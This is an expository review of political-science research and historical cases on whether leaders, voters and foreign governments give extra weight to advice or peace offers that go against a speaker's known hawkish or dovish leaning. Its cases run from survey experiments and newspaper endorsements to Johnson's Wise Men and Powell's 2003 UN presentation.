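Government officials can also influence opinion, but a president has some control over what they say in public. Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, combined a survey experiment with a case study of the 2009 American escalation in Afghanistan. She argues that presidents have reason to bargain with the advisers whose support or opposition would affect the public most. Dissent that badly hurts a president in an experiment may therefore be quieter in real life or never reach the public, while helpful support may be louder.

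This can badly mislead anyone who studies only the public record. Suppose a hawkish adviser's open opposition to a war would lower public support for the president by 10 points, and a dovish adviser's would lower it by 2. If the president can satisfy only one of them, he will satisfy the hawk. The public then hears only the dove's opposition, and a researcher who compares polls before and after will conclude that an adviser's dissent lowers a president's support by about 2 points.

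*War and the Inner Circle* (Saunders 2015) explains why such bargains appeal to leaders. Most voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from prominent figures. A leader who keeps the support of the most important figures can manage public opinion, and making deals with a few people is easier than with an electorate. But the leader may have to change the policy itself to get that support.

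Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that support a president wins by offering something in return can still be informative. They use a formal model and historical cases of arms control treaties, not an experiment. In the model, the president and a senator who specializes in defence know whether the foreign state can be trusted to keep a treaty, but other legislators do not. If the president is a dove, those legislators worry that he would sign even a treaty that the foreign state would break. The specialist's endorsement can reassure them, because she would not want to cut weapons unless the foreign state did too.

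For example, suppose that endorsing a treaty leaves the senator worse off by 2 if the foreign state will comply, because the cuts are deeper than she would like, and by 10 if it will cheat. The president offers her a weapons programme that she values at 3 in return for her endorsement. She will accept only if she expects the foreign state to comply, so her colleagues can trust her endorsement even though they know about the deal. If she valued the programme at 11, she would endorse the treaty either way, and her endorsement would not help them judge whether the foreign state will comply.

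The senator's colleagues need to see what she received, and Kreps et al. assume they can. Voters who watch a president and a general announce an agreed number of troops often cannot see what each gave up. They have more reason to doubt a hawk's support for a dovish policy if they suspect he got something large and unrelated in return.

Kreps and colleagues conclude that doves can win approval for arms control but have to make larger concessions than hawks. In 2010 Barack Obama secured Senate approval of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by agreeing to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons. The vote was 71 to 26, while George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had passed 94 to 0. The treaties differed in other ways, so this contrast illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

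In the model, a senator who is hostile to the president's party behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such hostility. This makes experiments that use party labels harder to interpret. If a Republican's support for a Democrat's peace policy persuades people, they may be responding to his hawkishness or to his crossing party lines. Trager and Vavreck's student experiment avoids this problem for presidents, but not for opposition parties.

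### Voters' response to hawks who seek peace

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran survey experiments on the adage that only Nixon could go to China. They found that a hawkish leader has an advantage over a dove with his own public when he seeks reconciliation with a foreign enemy. They also found support for two explanations, that voters are more confident in the policy when a hawk pursues it and that they are more likely to see a hawk who pursues it as a moderate. The models of Schultz and of Cukierman and Tommasi include both inferences.

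The hawk kept his advantage whether the peace effort succeeded or failed. If voters trusted him only because they thought he had good reasons to expect success, his advantage should have shrunk once they saw the effort fail. It persisted, which suggests they were also judging his character or motives. For example, they may have blamed a hawk's failure on bad luck and a dove's on naivety.

This makes insincere offers somewhat more tempting for a hawk than they seemed in the previous section, where a visible failure could hurt him more than looking moderate helped him. But a hawk whose offer fails may fare better than a dove whose offer fails and still fare worse than a hawk who made no offer. A hawk deciding whether to risk a peace offer therefore needs to know how he would fare if he stood firm.

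### How the same offer looks abroad

A peace offer also has to persuade the enemy, and a hawkish reputation can make that harder. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, asked Americans how the United States should respond to an offer from a foreign hawk or a foreign dove. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments in spring 2021, with 2,389 and 2,186 respondents.

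In both experiments, respondents read about a tense rivalry between the United States and Russia in the Arctic in 2027. A fictional Russian president, with a reputation for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions, said he hoped to find common ground and announced that he was closing some of Russia's Arctic bases. Respondents then said whether the American president should close some American bases, keep the same number or build more. In one experiment the United States began with nine bases and Russia with seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed.

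| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Average support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points (not significant) |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

A dove's offer won significantly more support in three of the four cases. The exception was the case in which Russia would still have had more bases than the United States after its gesture. Few respondents in that case wanted to close American bases, whoever led Russia. When the United States began as the weaker side, the size of the gesture mattered much more than the leader's reputation. Closing seven bases instead of one raised support by 26 points.

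Mattes and Weeks attribute the dove's advantage to sincerity. In both experiments, when Russia closed a single base, respondents were 31 points more likely to agree that a dovish Russian leader wanted peace than that a hawkish one did. But sincerity, at least as they measured it, may explain only part of the difference in support. When the United States was stronger, people who thought the leader wanted peace were 16 points more likely to favour closing American bases, after allowing for other characteristics. If reputation changes the beliefs of 31% of people, and this makes them 16 points more likely to favour closing bases, support rises by about 5 points, a third of the 16-point effect in the table. The yes-or-no question may have missed finer differences in trust, and the experimenters could not assign beliefs about sincerity at random.

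Mattes and Weeks tested other explanations and found no support for them. For example, respondents' preference for doves did not seem to come from a belief that doves were easier to exploit. Another explanation, which Mattes and Weeks attribute to Clare, is that foreigners prefer to settle with a dove when his domestic opposition is hawkish, because a hawkish successor would offer them less. But respondents favoured the dove even though the story described Russia as a non-democracy and mentioned no hawkish opposition.

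The findings at home and abroad are compatible because the two audiences are judging different things. Voters want to know whether concessions are wise. The facts about the enemy are the same whether a hawk or a dove is in office, so voters can start with the same belief about this under either leader and give more weight to the hawk's judgement. Foreigners want to know whether the leader making the offer really wants peace, and they start out thinking that a hawk is much less likely to want it.

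A numerical example shows how one offer can produce both results. If an offer of concessions counts as a judgement that restraint is wise, it has a likelihood ratio of 8 when it comes from the hawk in the fixed-tilt examples and about 1.6 when it comes from the dove. Abroad, a leader who wants peace is assumed to be five times as likely to make the offer as one who doesn't, whatever his reputation.

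| Audience and question | Leader | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home: are concessions wise? | Hawk | 40% | 84% |
| At home: are concessions wise? | Dove | 40% | 51% |
| Abroad: does he want peace? | Hawk | 20% | 56% |
| Abroad: does he want peace? | Dove | 70% | 92% |

The hawk's offer changes foreign opinion by 36 points and the dove's by 22, but foreigners still trust the dove more. All the respondents in the 2022 experiments read about an offer, so the results show how much they trusted each leader afterwards, not how far the offer had changed their minds. A foreign hawk's offer could be more informative than a dove's and still be less likely to get a favourable response.

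Mattes and Weeks expected a larger concession to help a hawk catch up with a dove in perceived sincerity. In the example it would, since an offer fifty times as likely to come from a leader who wanted peace would leave foreigners about 93% sure of the hawk and 99% sure of the dove. But in the survey, when the United States was stronger, the gap was 31 points after Russia closed one base and 28 points after it closed five. The survey figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, so the comparison is loose. Still, theories of costly signals suggest that closing most of Russia's Arctic bases should be strong evidence of peaceful intentions, and respondents apparently did not treat it that way.

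In Schultz's model of two distrustful states, a dove's offer was also more likely to be accepted by the other state. The leader best able to win support for peace at home may therefore be the one whose offer the enemy is most likely to refuse. Mattes and Weeks suggest, but did not test, that the best pairing could be a hawk in the country where domestic resistance to peace is high and a dove in the country where it is low.

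### From public opinion to private advice

Most of these experiments measure what ordinary citizens think of a politician's public decision, whereas a leader listening to an adviser in private has to make the decision herself. The Arctic experiments are a little closer to her situation because respondents recommended a policy instead of rating one, but the speaker was still a foreign leader with an interest in the answer.

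Officials might respond differently from the public. Mattes and Weeks looked separately at respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics, and their conclusions did not change. They also cite research by Joshua Kertzer, who found that elites and the public usually react to experimental treatments in similar ways. But people who resemble elites in these traits have not had to read an intelligence assessment before sending troops abroad. Mattes and Weeks acknowledge that real officials might rely less on reputation because they have better information, or rely on it more because they hold firmer views of the foreign leader.

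Survey respondents also learn a politician's leaning from a party label or a sentence or two, and they have no reason to doubt it. A leader must infer an adviser's leaning from years of ambiguous behaviour, and even a little doubt about it can greatly weaken the effect of his "no", as in the earlier fixed-tilt example. An experiment that states the leaning outright may therefore exaggerate how much against-leaning advice would sway a leader.

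Approval ratings also cannot show whether people give such advice the right amount of weight. To measure that for private advice, an experimenter would need to know how often each adviser is right, and then compare the leader's estimates, before and after the advice, of how likely force is to be wise. Cai and Wang's game has a correct answer to compare players' judgments against, but its players had no stake in a war and no history with each other. They also could not ask an adviser to explain a surprising recommendation, as a president probably would.

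## Statistics on crises, deliberations and endorsements

People in real crises have far more at stake than survey respondents, but nobody assigns the speakers at random. Political scientists have used records of these crises to study whether foreign rivals take democracies' threats more seriously, and whether hawkish advisers get hawkish policies. The closest measurement of advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning comes from newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates.

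### Do targets resist democracies less often?

Schultz's model implies that a rival should resist threats less often when they come from a government with a free opposition, because democratic politics reveals which governments would really fight. He tested this against the opposite prediction, that targets should resist democracies more often because war is worse for democratic leaders than for autocrats, so more of their threats are bluffs.

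Schultz published a version of the test in 1999, two years before his book, using a standard list of disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The state that acted first was the challenger, and the target counted as resisting if it made any military response, even a threat. He classed a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale of political institutions from −10 to 10. About a quarter of the challengers were democratic by this measure.

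The disputes run from 1816 to 1980. Outside the two world wars, targets resisted 62% of the time. Schultz controlled for differences in power, shared borders, alliances and type of demand, and found that targets were less likely to resist democracies. In a typical dispute over policy between two neighbouring minor powers, the estimated chance of resistance was 43% if the challenger was not a democracy and 34% if it was. When he included disputes that began during the world wars, the effect shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

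This test measured regime type but included no data on what opposition parties said. Schultz acknowledges that two other explanations predict fewer acts of resistance, just as his opposition model does. One is that voters punish democratic leaders for backing down, and the other is that outsiders can more easily see what a democracy intends.

Schultz (2001), in *Credibility confirmed*, predicts that targets will resist a threat less often if the opposition supports it than if it comes from a non-democratic government. He also examines particular crises in more depth to see whether parties and foreign governments behaved as the model predicts. That evidence bears more directly on endorsements than the large statistical test does, but it covers fewer crises.

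### The objections of Downes and Sechser

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argue in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the usual datasets are unsuitable for this question. Many of the disputes in them involve no coercive threat, and their outcome records do not show whether the target did what the challenger wanted.

Schultz's own account gives some support to both complaints. In about 27% of his cases the challenger made no demand to change anything, although he reports that dropping these cases does not affect his results. He also notes that a target that makes no military response may still have done something else. If a state holds menacing exercises on its neighbour's border and the neighbour ignores them, Schultz's measure records no resistance, even though the neighbour has conceded nothing.

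Downes and Sechser used a new list of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) sets out the rules for inclusion. One state must explicitly demand that another make a material change to the existing situation, and must threaten force if it refuses. China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea is excluded because American troops had not yet crossed the border and China was asking them to stay where they were. Robert Kennedy's private threat to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis is included because the Soviets believed that the president had approved it.

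With these data, Downes and Sechser found no evidence that democracies' threats were more likely to succeed than other states' threats.

Their measure of success is closer to what the theory is about, but a threat can fail even when the target believes it. Sechser includes threats that may have been insincere, because excluding them would require hindsight. Austria wanted Serbia to reject its ultimatum in 1914, and some scholars think the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Iraq did. Neither failure would show that the target doubted the threat. A government whose threats are credible may also demand more. If it raises its demands until targets are as likely to refuse it as any other government, its success rate will look ordinary even though its credibility has gained it better terms.

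The list of 210 threats is also short for this purpose. Suppose a quarter of them came from democracies, and targets resisted 42% of those and 50% of the rest. By a rough calculation, a sample of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in six.

### Replies to the null result

One reply is that democracies differ too much to treat as one group. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum argue in *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places* (2014) that voters can hold a leader to a threat only if opposition parties can expose a retreat and news media reach the public. Comparing the average democracy with the average autocracy could then hide an effect in some democracies.

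Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang reply differently in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015). Leaders try to avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the penalties that make a threat credible seldom appear in the record. Kurizaki and Whang estimated these penalties with a statistical model of both states' choices. They concluded that democratic leaders face larger penalties and that targets are more likely to give way as a result. Their conclusion depends on the model describing those choices correctly.

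Researchers re-estimated Schultz's results using disputes up to 2001 and found that democratic challengers did no better than other challengers in territorial disputes, and often did worse.

None of this settles whether an opposition's endorsement makes a threat more credible. Suppose that targets resist 50% of threats from autocracies, 35% of democratic threats that the opposition endorses and 70% of those it criticizes. If oppositions endorse 57% of threats, targets will also resist about 50% of democratic threats overall. A comparison of regime types would then show no difference, even though the opposition's position changes the rate of resistance by 35 percentage points.

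The null result counts more against Schultz's broader theory. In his model, governments that expect criticism make fewer threats, so most of the threats that democracies do make should have opposition support. If oppositions endorsed 80% of them in this example, targets would resist democracies only 42% of the time, and democracies should do better overall. A sample of 210 cases would usually miss that eight-point gap, so the null result doesn't rule out a modest version of the theory. A very large effect, like the one in the earlier bluffing example, is harder to reconcile with Downes and Sechser's findings.

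### What advisers said to Cold War presidents

To measure advisers' leanings separately from their advice, Jost and colleagues used surveys that asked American foreign policy elites 15 questions about matters such as containing communism by force and whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They trained a statistical model to predict the answers from each respondent's background, including party, education, age, and military and diplomatic experience, then used it to estimate the hawkishness of the 1,134 people who spoke in the 2,685 meetings they studied. Because Democrats became more dovish and Republicans more hawkish during the Cold War, the researchers adjusted senior officials' scores for their period in office.

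In a sample of 270 meetings, about a third of presidents' contributions were requests for information or opinions, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. Advisers' leanings predicted what they talked about. The share of words about diplomacy was about three-quarters lower for the most hawkish speaker in an administration than for the most dovish. In a separate sample of 425 meetings, people more hawkish than 80% of the group were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than people more hawkish than only 20% of it.

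The researchers identified 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 conflictual and 248 cooperative. They scored each meeting by the average hawkishness of its advisers, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions also rose with hawkishness, from about 0.13 per meeting in the least hawkish meetings to about 0.41 in the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, but with only eight presidents this is weak evidence that presidents' leanings don't matter.

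Presidents might have invited hawks when they already meant to act aggressively, so Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration and allowed for the topics on the agenda. They found a similar result when they set the meetings aside and compared the leanings of the most senior officials with how often the United States entered military disputes each month. Presidents also did not simply appoint people like themselves, since the officials they chose were no closer to them in hawkishness than the runners-up for the same posts. This fits Malis's finding that leaders often appoint defence ministers from the other side. These checks make it more likely that the advisers had some influence, though a president could still have changed whom he listened to in ways that were not recorded.

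The study did not test whether presidents gave extra weight to advice that went against an adviser's known leaning, so it provides no evidence that they did. A hawk who argues at length against an invasion raises the meeting's hawkishness score as much as a hawk who argues for one. If the argument against invasion succeeds, the case appears in the data as a hawkish meeting that produced a restrained decision, which counts against the main finding.

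Jost and colleagues note that advisers may have reason to argue against type to be more persuasive, but that on average they do not. They also tested whether advisers had more or less influence when their leanings differed from the president's, and found no significant difference. This test is more relevant to whether advice against type is especially credible, but it compares different kinds of adviser, not the same adviser arguing with and against a known leaning.

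The 72% figure suggests that against-leaning advice was fairly common. If a hawk and a dove of the kinds compared there spoke equally often, the dove would make 100 calls for coercion for every 172 from the hawk, or more than a third of the total. However, the model probably mislabeled some of those doves. To illustrate the effect of such errors with hawks, suppose that the model labels 100 advisers as hawks but 20 of them are really doves, and that true hawks advise restraint 20% of the time and true doves 60%. If each adviser made one recommendation, the supposed hawks would advise restraint 28 times, and 12 of those recommendations would come from doves whose careers made them look hawkish. A president who had worked with these doves for years would know their real leaning, so their advice would not surprise him.

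The same archive could support a more direct test. Researchers would need to record recommendations for restraint as well as force, match each one to the decision that followed, and find a better measure of what the president thought of the adviser.

### Surprising newspaper endorsements

The best field evidence for the mechanism comes from elections. In *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011), the advisers are newspapers and the decision makers are their readers. A newspaper usually has a known political leaning, and it recommends a candidate during the campaign.

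In their model, voters do not know which candidate is more able. The newspaper has better but imperfect information, and it endorses the Democrat if the evidence in his favour is above the paper's own threshold. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold. Readers know the threshold, so they can work out how strong the evidence must have been. If *p* is the threshold, measured in standard deviations from neutral, an endorsement of the Democrat moves their estimate of the candidates' relative ability in proportion to

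φ(*p*) / [1 − Φ(*p*)]

where φ is the height of the normal bell curve at *p* and Φ is the share of the curve below it. An endorsement of the Republican moves the estimate the other way, in proportion to φ(*p*) / Φ(*p*). The table applies these formulas to three papers.

| Newspaper | How often it endorses the Democrat | Effect of endorsing the Democrat | Effect of endorsing the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
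| Neutral | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Left-leaning (*p* = −1) | 84% | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Very left-leaning (*p* = −2) | 98% | 0.06 | 2.37 |

A Republican endorsement from the left-leaning paper should move readers about five times as far as a Democratic one. This is Calvert's result for a noisy adviser with a threshold, which Chiang and Knight cite. They add that the effect depends on the advice being coarse. If the paper published a number for the evidence, readers who knew its bias could subtract it and learn as much as they would from a neutral paper.

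To test the model, Chiang and Knight used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns, which asked people which newspaper they read and how they planned to vote. They found the date of each paper's endorsement and compared how its readers planned to vote before and after it. Comparing the readers of different papers would have been misleading, because people choose papers they agree with. They inferred each paper's leaning from its ownership and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement.

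Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, and the effect was larger when the endorsement was more surprising. Endorsements from extremely biased papers had little or no effect. The Brown Daily Herald's *surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), which covered an early version of the study, put the change in voting intentions at under 1% for predictable endorsements and up to 3% for surprising ones. Brown University (2011) named the *New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News*'s endorsement of George W. Bush as the least credible in 2000 among the top 20 papers. Each persuaded less than 1% of the paper's readers to switch. The surprising endorsements from the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post* had the largest effects.

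These results show that people adjust for an adviser's leaning when they make a real choice, and in the direction that theory predicts. Even the largest effects were small, although most readers had probably made up their minds already. Chiang and Knight found larger effects among moderates, so if papers that make surprising endorsements have more moderate readers, part of the difference could come from the readers rather than the surprise.

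### The selection problem

An adviser goes against his leaning when the facts are strong enough to overcome it. Other people can often see some of those facts for themselves. So if the leader does what the adviser recommends, or the policy turns out well, the advice may have had no effect on the decision or the outcome.

Suppose the leader from the earlier example, who favours war when the strength of the case is above 0.45, can now see that strength perfectly and ignores all advice. A hawk with a threshold of 0.30 advises restraint only when the case is weaker than that, and the leader holds back every time. A dove with a threshold of 0.60 advises restraint whenever the case is below 0.60, and the leader holds back in only 75% of those cases. A researcher reading the minutes would find that she "followed" the hawk's advice against war more often than the dove's, and might conclude that the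 hawk was more persuasive, even though neither adviser influenced her.

The researcher could avoid this mistake by comparing only cases of equal strength. In cases below 0.30, both advisers say "no", and the leader holds back regardless of which one gave the advice. But historians usually know how strong a case looked at the time only from what the advisers said about it.

Opposition parties create the same problem. Suppose that half of a government's threats are strong, and targets resist 20% of them, while the other half are weak, and targets resist 60%. The opposition endorses 90% of the strong threats and 20% of the weak ones. Targets will then resist 27% of the endorsed threats and 56% of the criticized ones, even if no foreign official has heard what the opposition said, because targets can see the same evidence of strength as the opposition, such as the number of ships the challenger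 has. So even a study that coded every opposition party's position would need to separate the effect of the endorsement from the effect of the facts behind it.

Selection can also make endorsements look less useful than they are. If governments drop most of the threats that the opposition would criticize, the criticized threats they still make may come from unusually determined leaders, and targets would have good reason to give way despite the criticism. In the meetings that Jost and colleagues studied, a hawk who expected to lose the argument might have kept his doubts to himself, leaving only the cases where the president was ready to agree.

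Chiang and Knight deal with the problem best because they know when each endorsement appeared and can compare readers of different newspapers on the same day. A scandal or a good debate that moved voters everywhere should not distort their results. Local news could still distort them if it led a newspaper to make a surprising endorsement and also moved that newspaper's readers at about the same time.

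Nothing similar is available for private advice on war. There is one leader and usually one decision, so researchers can't compare him with a leader who saw the same intelligence but didn't hear the advice. Sometimes an adviser happens to be ill or travelling when a crisis begins, and historians could compare what happened with and without him. That would help to show how much his presence matters, but not how much more his advice counts when he argues against his leaning, because illness or travel doesn't change which side he argues for.

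## Historical cases of advice and action against type

Historians can sometimes learn how a leader or a foreign government interpreted surprising advice, because the listener wrote down that interpretation or voiced it in front of a note-taker. Such records are most useful for checking whether the listener noticed that the speaker was going against his leaning, and how the listener explained it.

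### Fashoda in 1898 and Suez in 1956

In 1898 a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Lord Salisbury's Conservative government in Britain demanded that it leave. Several Liberal leaders, including the former prime minister Lord Rosebery, publicly supported him, even though their party might have gained if the confrontation had gone badly. In early November France agreed to withdraw without a fight.

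Schultz would predict this when the opposition backs a threat. But Rosebery was hardly speaking against his own leaning. He belonged to the imperialist wing of the Liberal party, and his government had warned France away from the upper Nile in 1895. The French might also well have retreated even if every Liberal had stayed silent, because the British navy was much stronger than theirs, their Russian ally offered little help, and the Dreyfus affair was dividing their country.

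When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, Anthony Eden's Conservative government prepared to use force. The Labour opposition objected, as most people would have expected, since it had a strong pacifist element and saw a chance to bring the government down. Ramsay, who uses the crisis to illustrate his model, shows that foreigners paid attention to Labour's objections. Cairo Radio rebroadcast Labour speeches, and Egyptian delegates at the United Nations repeatedly quoted the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell.

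Salisbury's grandson, who had served in Eden's cabinet, complained in 1957 that Cairo Radio had relayed all of Gaitskell's speeches except the first. He wanted to blame Labour for the government's failure. Gaitskell had condemned Nasser in the omitted speech, so Egypt seems to have broadcast what suited it. That does not show that Nasser changed his mind about what Britain would do.

There is some evidence that he did. Ramsay, drawing on the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal, reports that Nasser became more relaxed and less willing to compromise as the crisis went on. By then Labour and the American government had both come out against force, and Nasser had American intelligence reports that Eden's health was failing. It is hard to say how much Labour's criticism added, because several signs pointed the same way.

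If Nasser concluded that Britain would not fight, he was wrong. British and French forces attacked Egypt that autumn and stopped only under heavy American pressure. In Schultz's model, the opposition's criticism is a sign that the government is bluffing. Eden was not bluffing, but his policy failed. Labour's criticism was therefore a better guide to the war's outcome than to whether Britain would fight.

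The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told Gaitskell privately that the British public did not support its government over Suez. Gaitskell found himself disagreeing, and said afterwards that the Americans had underestimated how firmly his country felt. Polls partly supported Dulles's claim. Only 37% of British voters favoured using force, and approval of the government's handling of the crisis fell from 43.5% in early August to 25% about a month later. But Dulles also had a motive to see Britain as divided, because that view helped him justify opposing an ally.

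### The Wise Men change their minds

The fullest record of advisers turning against a war they had supported comes from Lyndon Johnson's White House. In November 1967 Johnson consulted a group of senior figures from past and present administrations, known as the Wise Men, about Vietnam. In *376. Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, proposed asking them whether the United States should get out and having an aide tally each man's answers.

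The group rejected withdrawal. According to the blog post *November 2* (2006), former secretary of state Dean Acheson answered "Absolutely not", and Rostow's predecessor, McGeorge Bundy, called it "as impossible as it is undesirable". *This Day In History* adds that the group wanted the government to give the public more optimistic reports.

The Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks on cities across South Vietnam that began in late January 1968, made such optimism hard to sustain. Johnson reconvened the group in March. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume VI, Vietnam, January-August 1968* includes notes of the meeting and a memorandum in which Rostow explains that he had kept the questions close to November's so that Johnson could "gauge the change of view". Researchers can seldom compare the same advisers' answers to nearly the same questions before and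 after they changed sides.

On 26 March Bundy told Johnson there had been "a very significant shift". He said Acheson had spoken for the majority in concluding that the United States could not finish the job in the time it had left and should begin to disengage.

| Adviser | Present in November 1967, as Johnson recalled | Position on 26 March 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson, McGeorge Bundy, Arthur Dean, Douglas Dillon | Yes | Begin to disengage |
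| George Ball | Yes | Begin to disengage, and stop the bombing |
| Cyrus Vance | No | Begin to disengage, and stop the bombing |
| Henry Cabot Lodge | Yes | Stay, but protect the population instead of hunting enemy units |
| Omar Bradley, Maxwell Taylor, Robert Murphy | Yes | Do what the military commanders suggest |
| Abe Fortas | Yes | Make no peace overture now |
| Matthew Ridgway | No | Strengthen the South Vietnamese army to finish within two years |

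Six men wanted to disengage, but two of them had given Johnson little reason to expect otherwise. Ball had doubted the war for years, and Vance had missed the November meeting.

The labels are also less precise than they look. Bundy listed Bradley among those who would follow the commanders, yet Bradley told Johnson that the bombing had to stop if the pope or the UN secretary-general would suggest it. Lodge objected when Johnson counted him among those who wanted to disengage. The notes also record Bundy as saying that most of the group favoured "a substantial escalation", which contradicts the rest of his summary and is probably a slip.

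### What Johnson made of the reversal

Johnson wanted to know what had changed their minds. "You have been hearing things I haven't," he said, according to Lodge, and he promised to find the officials who had briefed them the night before. He said he might reach the same conclusion once he had heard what they heard. When advisers recommend something against their known leaning, it is sensible to look for the facts behind the recommendation.

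But Johnson already had another explanation for the Wise Men's change of heart. That morning he had complained to Generals Earle Wheeler and Creighton Abrams that the briefings had been depressing and that the government's civilians were "cutting our guts out". If gloomy officials had misled the Wise Men, their new view reflected those officials' gloom rather than conditions in Vietnam.

The Office of the Historian describes three briefings, which were mixed in tone. General William DePuy gave an encouraging account of the fighting. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, then asked him how many enemy soldiers had died, how many were usually wounded for each one killed, and how many were left. By DePuy's figures, 80,000 had died and three were wounded for each death, so the enemy should have lost 320,000 men, more than the 230,000 or 240,000 he thought it had. Goldberg asked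 whom the Americans were still fighting. A CIA official was less hopeful than DePuy, and Philip Habib of the State Department said the United States could not win militarily. Johnson also sent Wheeler and Abrams to give the group a more positive account over lunch the next day, so its members heard the case for the war as well.

Taylor, who had heard the same briefings, said they left him no more discouraged than before. He suspected that people accustomed to bad news noticed the bad news.

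The advisers had shared their briefings, so Johnson could not treat their advice as independent evidence. Suppose the advice of each of the four who changed sides had a likelihood ratio of 8 against the war. If each had reached his view independently, their combined ratio would be 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096. If all four had simply believed Habib, it would be close to 8. The advisers were probably somewhere between these cases. Acheson, for example, had begun asking questions earlier. The Office of the Historian's *125. Memorandum for the Record* shows that on 14 March he proposed a "careful, factual" study of the previous year in Vietnam.

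Some of their reasoning concerned American politics, which Johnson already understood. Acheson said that reactions at home limited the time available. Johnson had told the generals that same morning, "We have no support for the war."

### How much the meeting changed

On 31 March Johnson announced that he was stopping part of the bombing of North Vietnam and would not run for re-election. Much of this policy was under discussion before the Wise Men met, so it can't all be credited to them. On 22 March the new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, had proposed ending the bombing north of the 20th parallel, and by 25 March the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had drafted an announcement of a partial halt. Officials had also cut back the military's request for 206,000 more men. According to EBSCO, a review early in the month granted only 22,000. On the morning of 26 March, Wheeler said the commanders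 would settle for 13,500 and some air squadrons.

The National Security Council's history of the speech, in the LBJ Library's *The March 31st Speech* (2025), lists among its questions what influence the group had on the president and how long before 28 March he had decided on the partial halt. The meeting could still have mattered politically. If the president had continued the war after 26 March, he would have done so without some of its most respected supporters, which would have been a problem for him even if he thought they were wrong about Vietnam.

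Clifford's change of view probably had more influence on the details. He had replaced Robert McNamara on 1 March, and most people expected him to support the war. Johnson knew more of his history, because Clifford had privately warned him in 1965 that a ground war could become a quagmire. But Clifford had backed the effort once the troops were committed. By 22 March he was telling Johnson that the military had no plan for victory and that the public saw more men going into "a bottomless pit".

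Later that day, Johnson complained to Senator Richard Russell by telephone that nearly all the leading civilians McNamara had brought into the Pentagon wanted to surrender. He called Paul Nitze, Clifford's deputy, "insubordinate" for refusing to defend the policy before Congress. He did not include Clifford in this group, and he accepted Clifford's explanation that he could not replace them all quickly. Johnson seems to have judged the same kind of doubt differently depending on who expressed it.

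Clifford had also spoken to the Wise Men at dinner on 25 March, setting out a choice between expanding the war, "muddling along" and reducing the American role. Their advice the next day therefore partly repeated his. If Johnson took it as independent confirmation of what Clifford had been telling him, he counted some of the same evidence twice.

A leader can also follow advice without believing it. The Office of the Historian's *167. Editorial Note* records that on 30 March, Clifford and other advisers got Johnson to agree not to announce a call-up of reservists for Vietnam. He said he would do it however they wanted, adding, "I'm just worn down on it." The decision alone would suggest that they had convinced him.

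### George Ball and the cost of being predictable

George Ball told the March meeting that he had thought since 1961 that American aims in Vietnam were unattainable. In October 1964, as under secretary of state, he had written a long memorandum challenging the case for escalation. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, recalled that Johnson had asked for it at a meeting on 3 October, but the Office of the Historian's *370. Editorial Note* reports that neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows a meeting that day.

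It matters whether an official dissents on his own initiative, because one who argues against a policy on the president's orders may not believe what he says. Ball did believe his arguments, but the administration came to treat him as its in-house devil's advocate. Because a devil's advocate argues against a policy whatever the facts, giving Ball that role let Johnson's officials listen to him politely and learn nothing from the fact that he disagreed.

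They could still have learned from his reasons. In the fixed-tilt example, a dove's bare "no" was too weak to stop a leader who was 85% sure of war. But a leader can check the arguments and evidence in a memorandum for herself, and once she has, its author's leaning matters less.

A leader who waits for hawks to object may get a more convincing warning, but it may come too late. Ball reached his conclusion years before Acheson and McGeorge Bundy did. Johnson heard it from them about three and a half years after Ball's memorandum, when he had half a million troops in Vietnam.

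### Powell, Scowcroft and the war in Iraq

Colin Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 persuaded people partly because they knew he had been reluctant to invade Iraq. In Karlin's account, Vice President Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld were enthusiastic about war and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, played a restrained role, which left Powell to argue for caution. When he told the council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, listeners could reason that the evidence must be strong if it had convinced him. Mary McGrory, a liberal columnist at the *Washington Post* who had been hard to convince, wrote the next day that he had persuaded her.

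Powell's central claims were false. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and none of the mobile biological weapons laboratories he had described. Powell had been reluctant about the war, but his information about Iraq came from the same intelligence agencies the hawks relied on. Those agencies had believed an Iraqi defector who invented his story about the laboratories.

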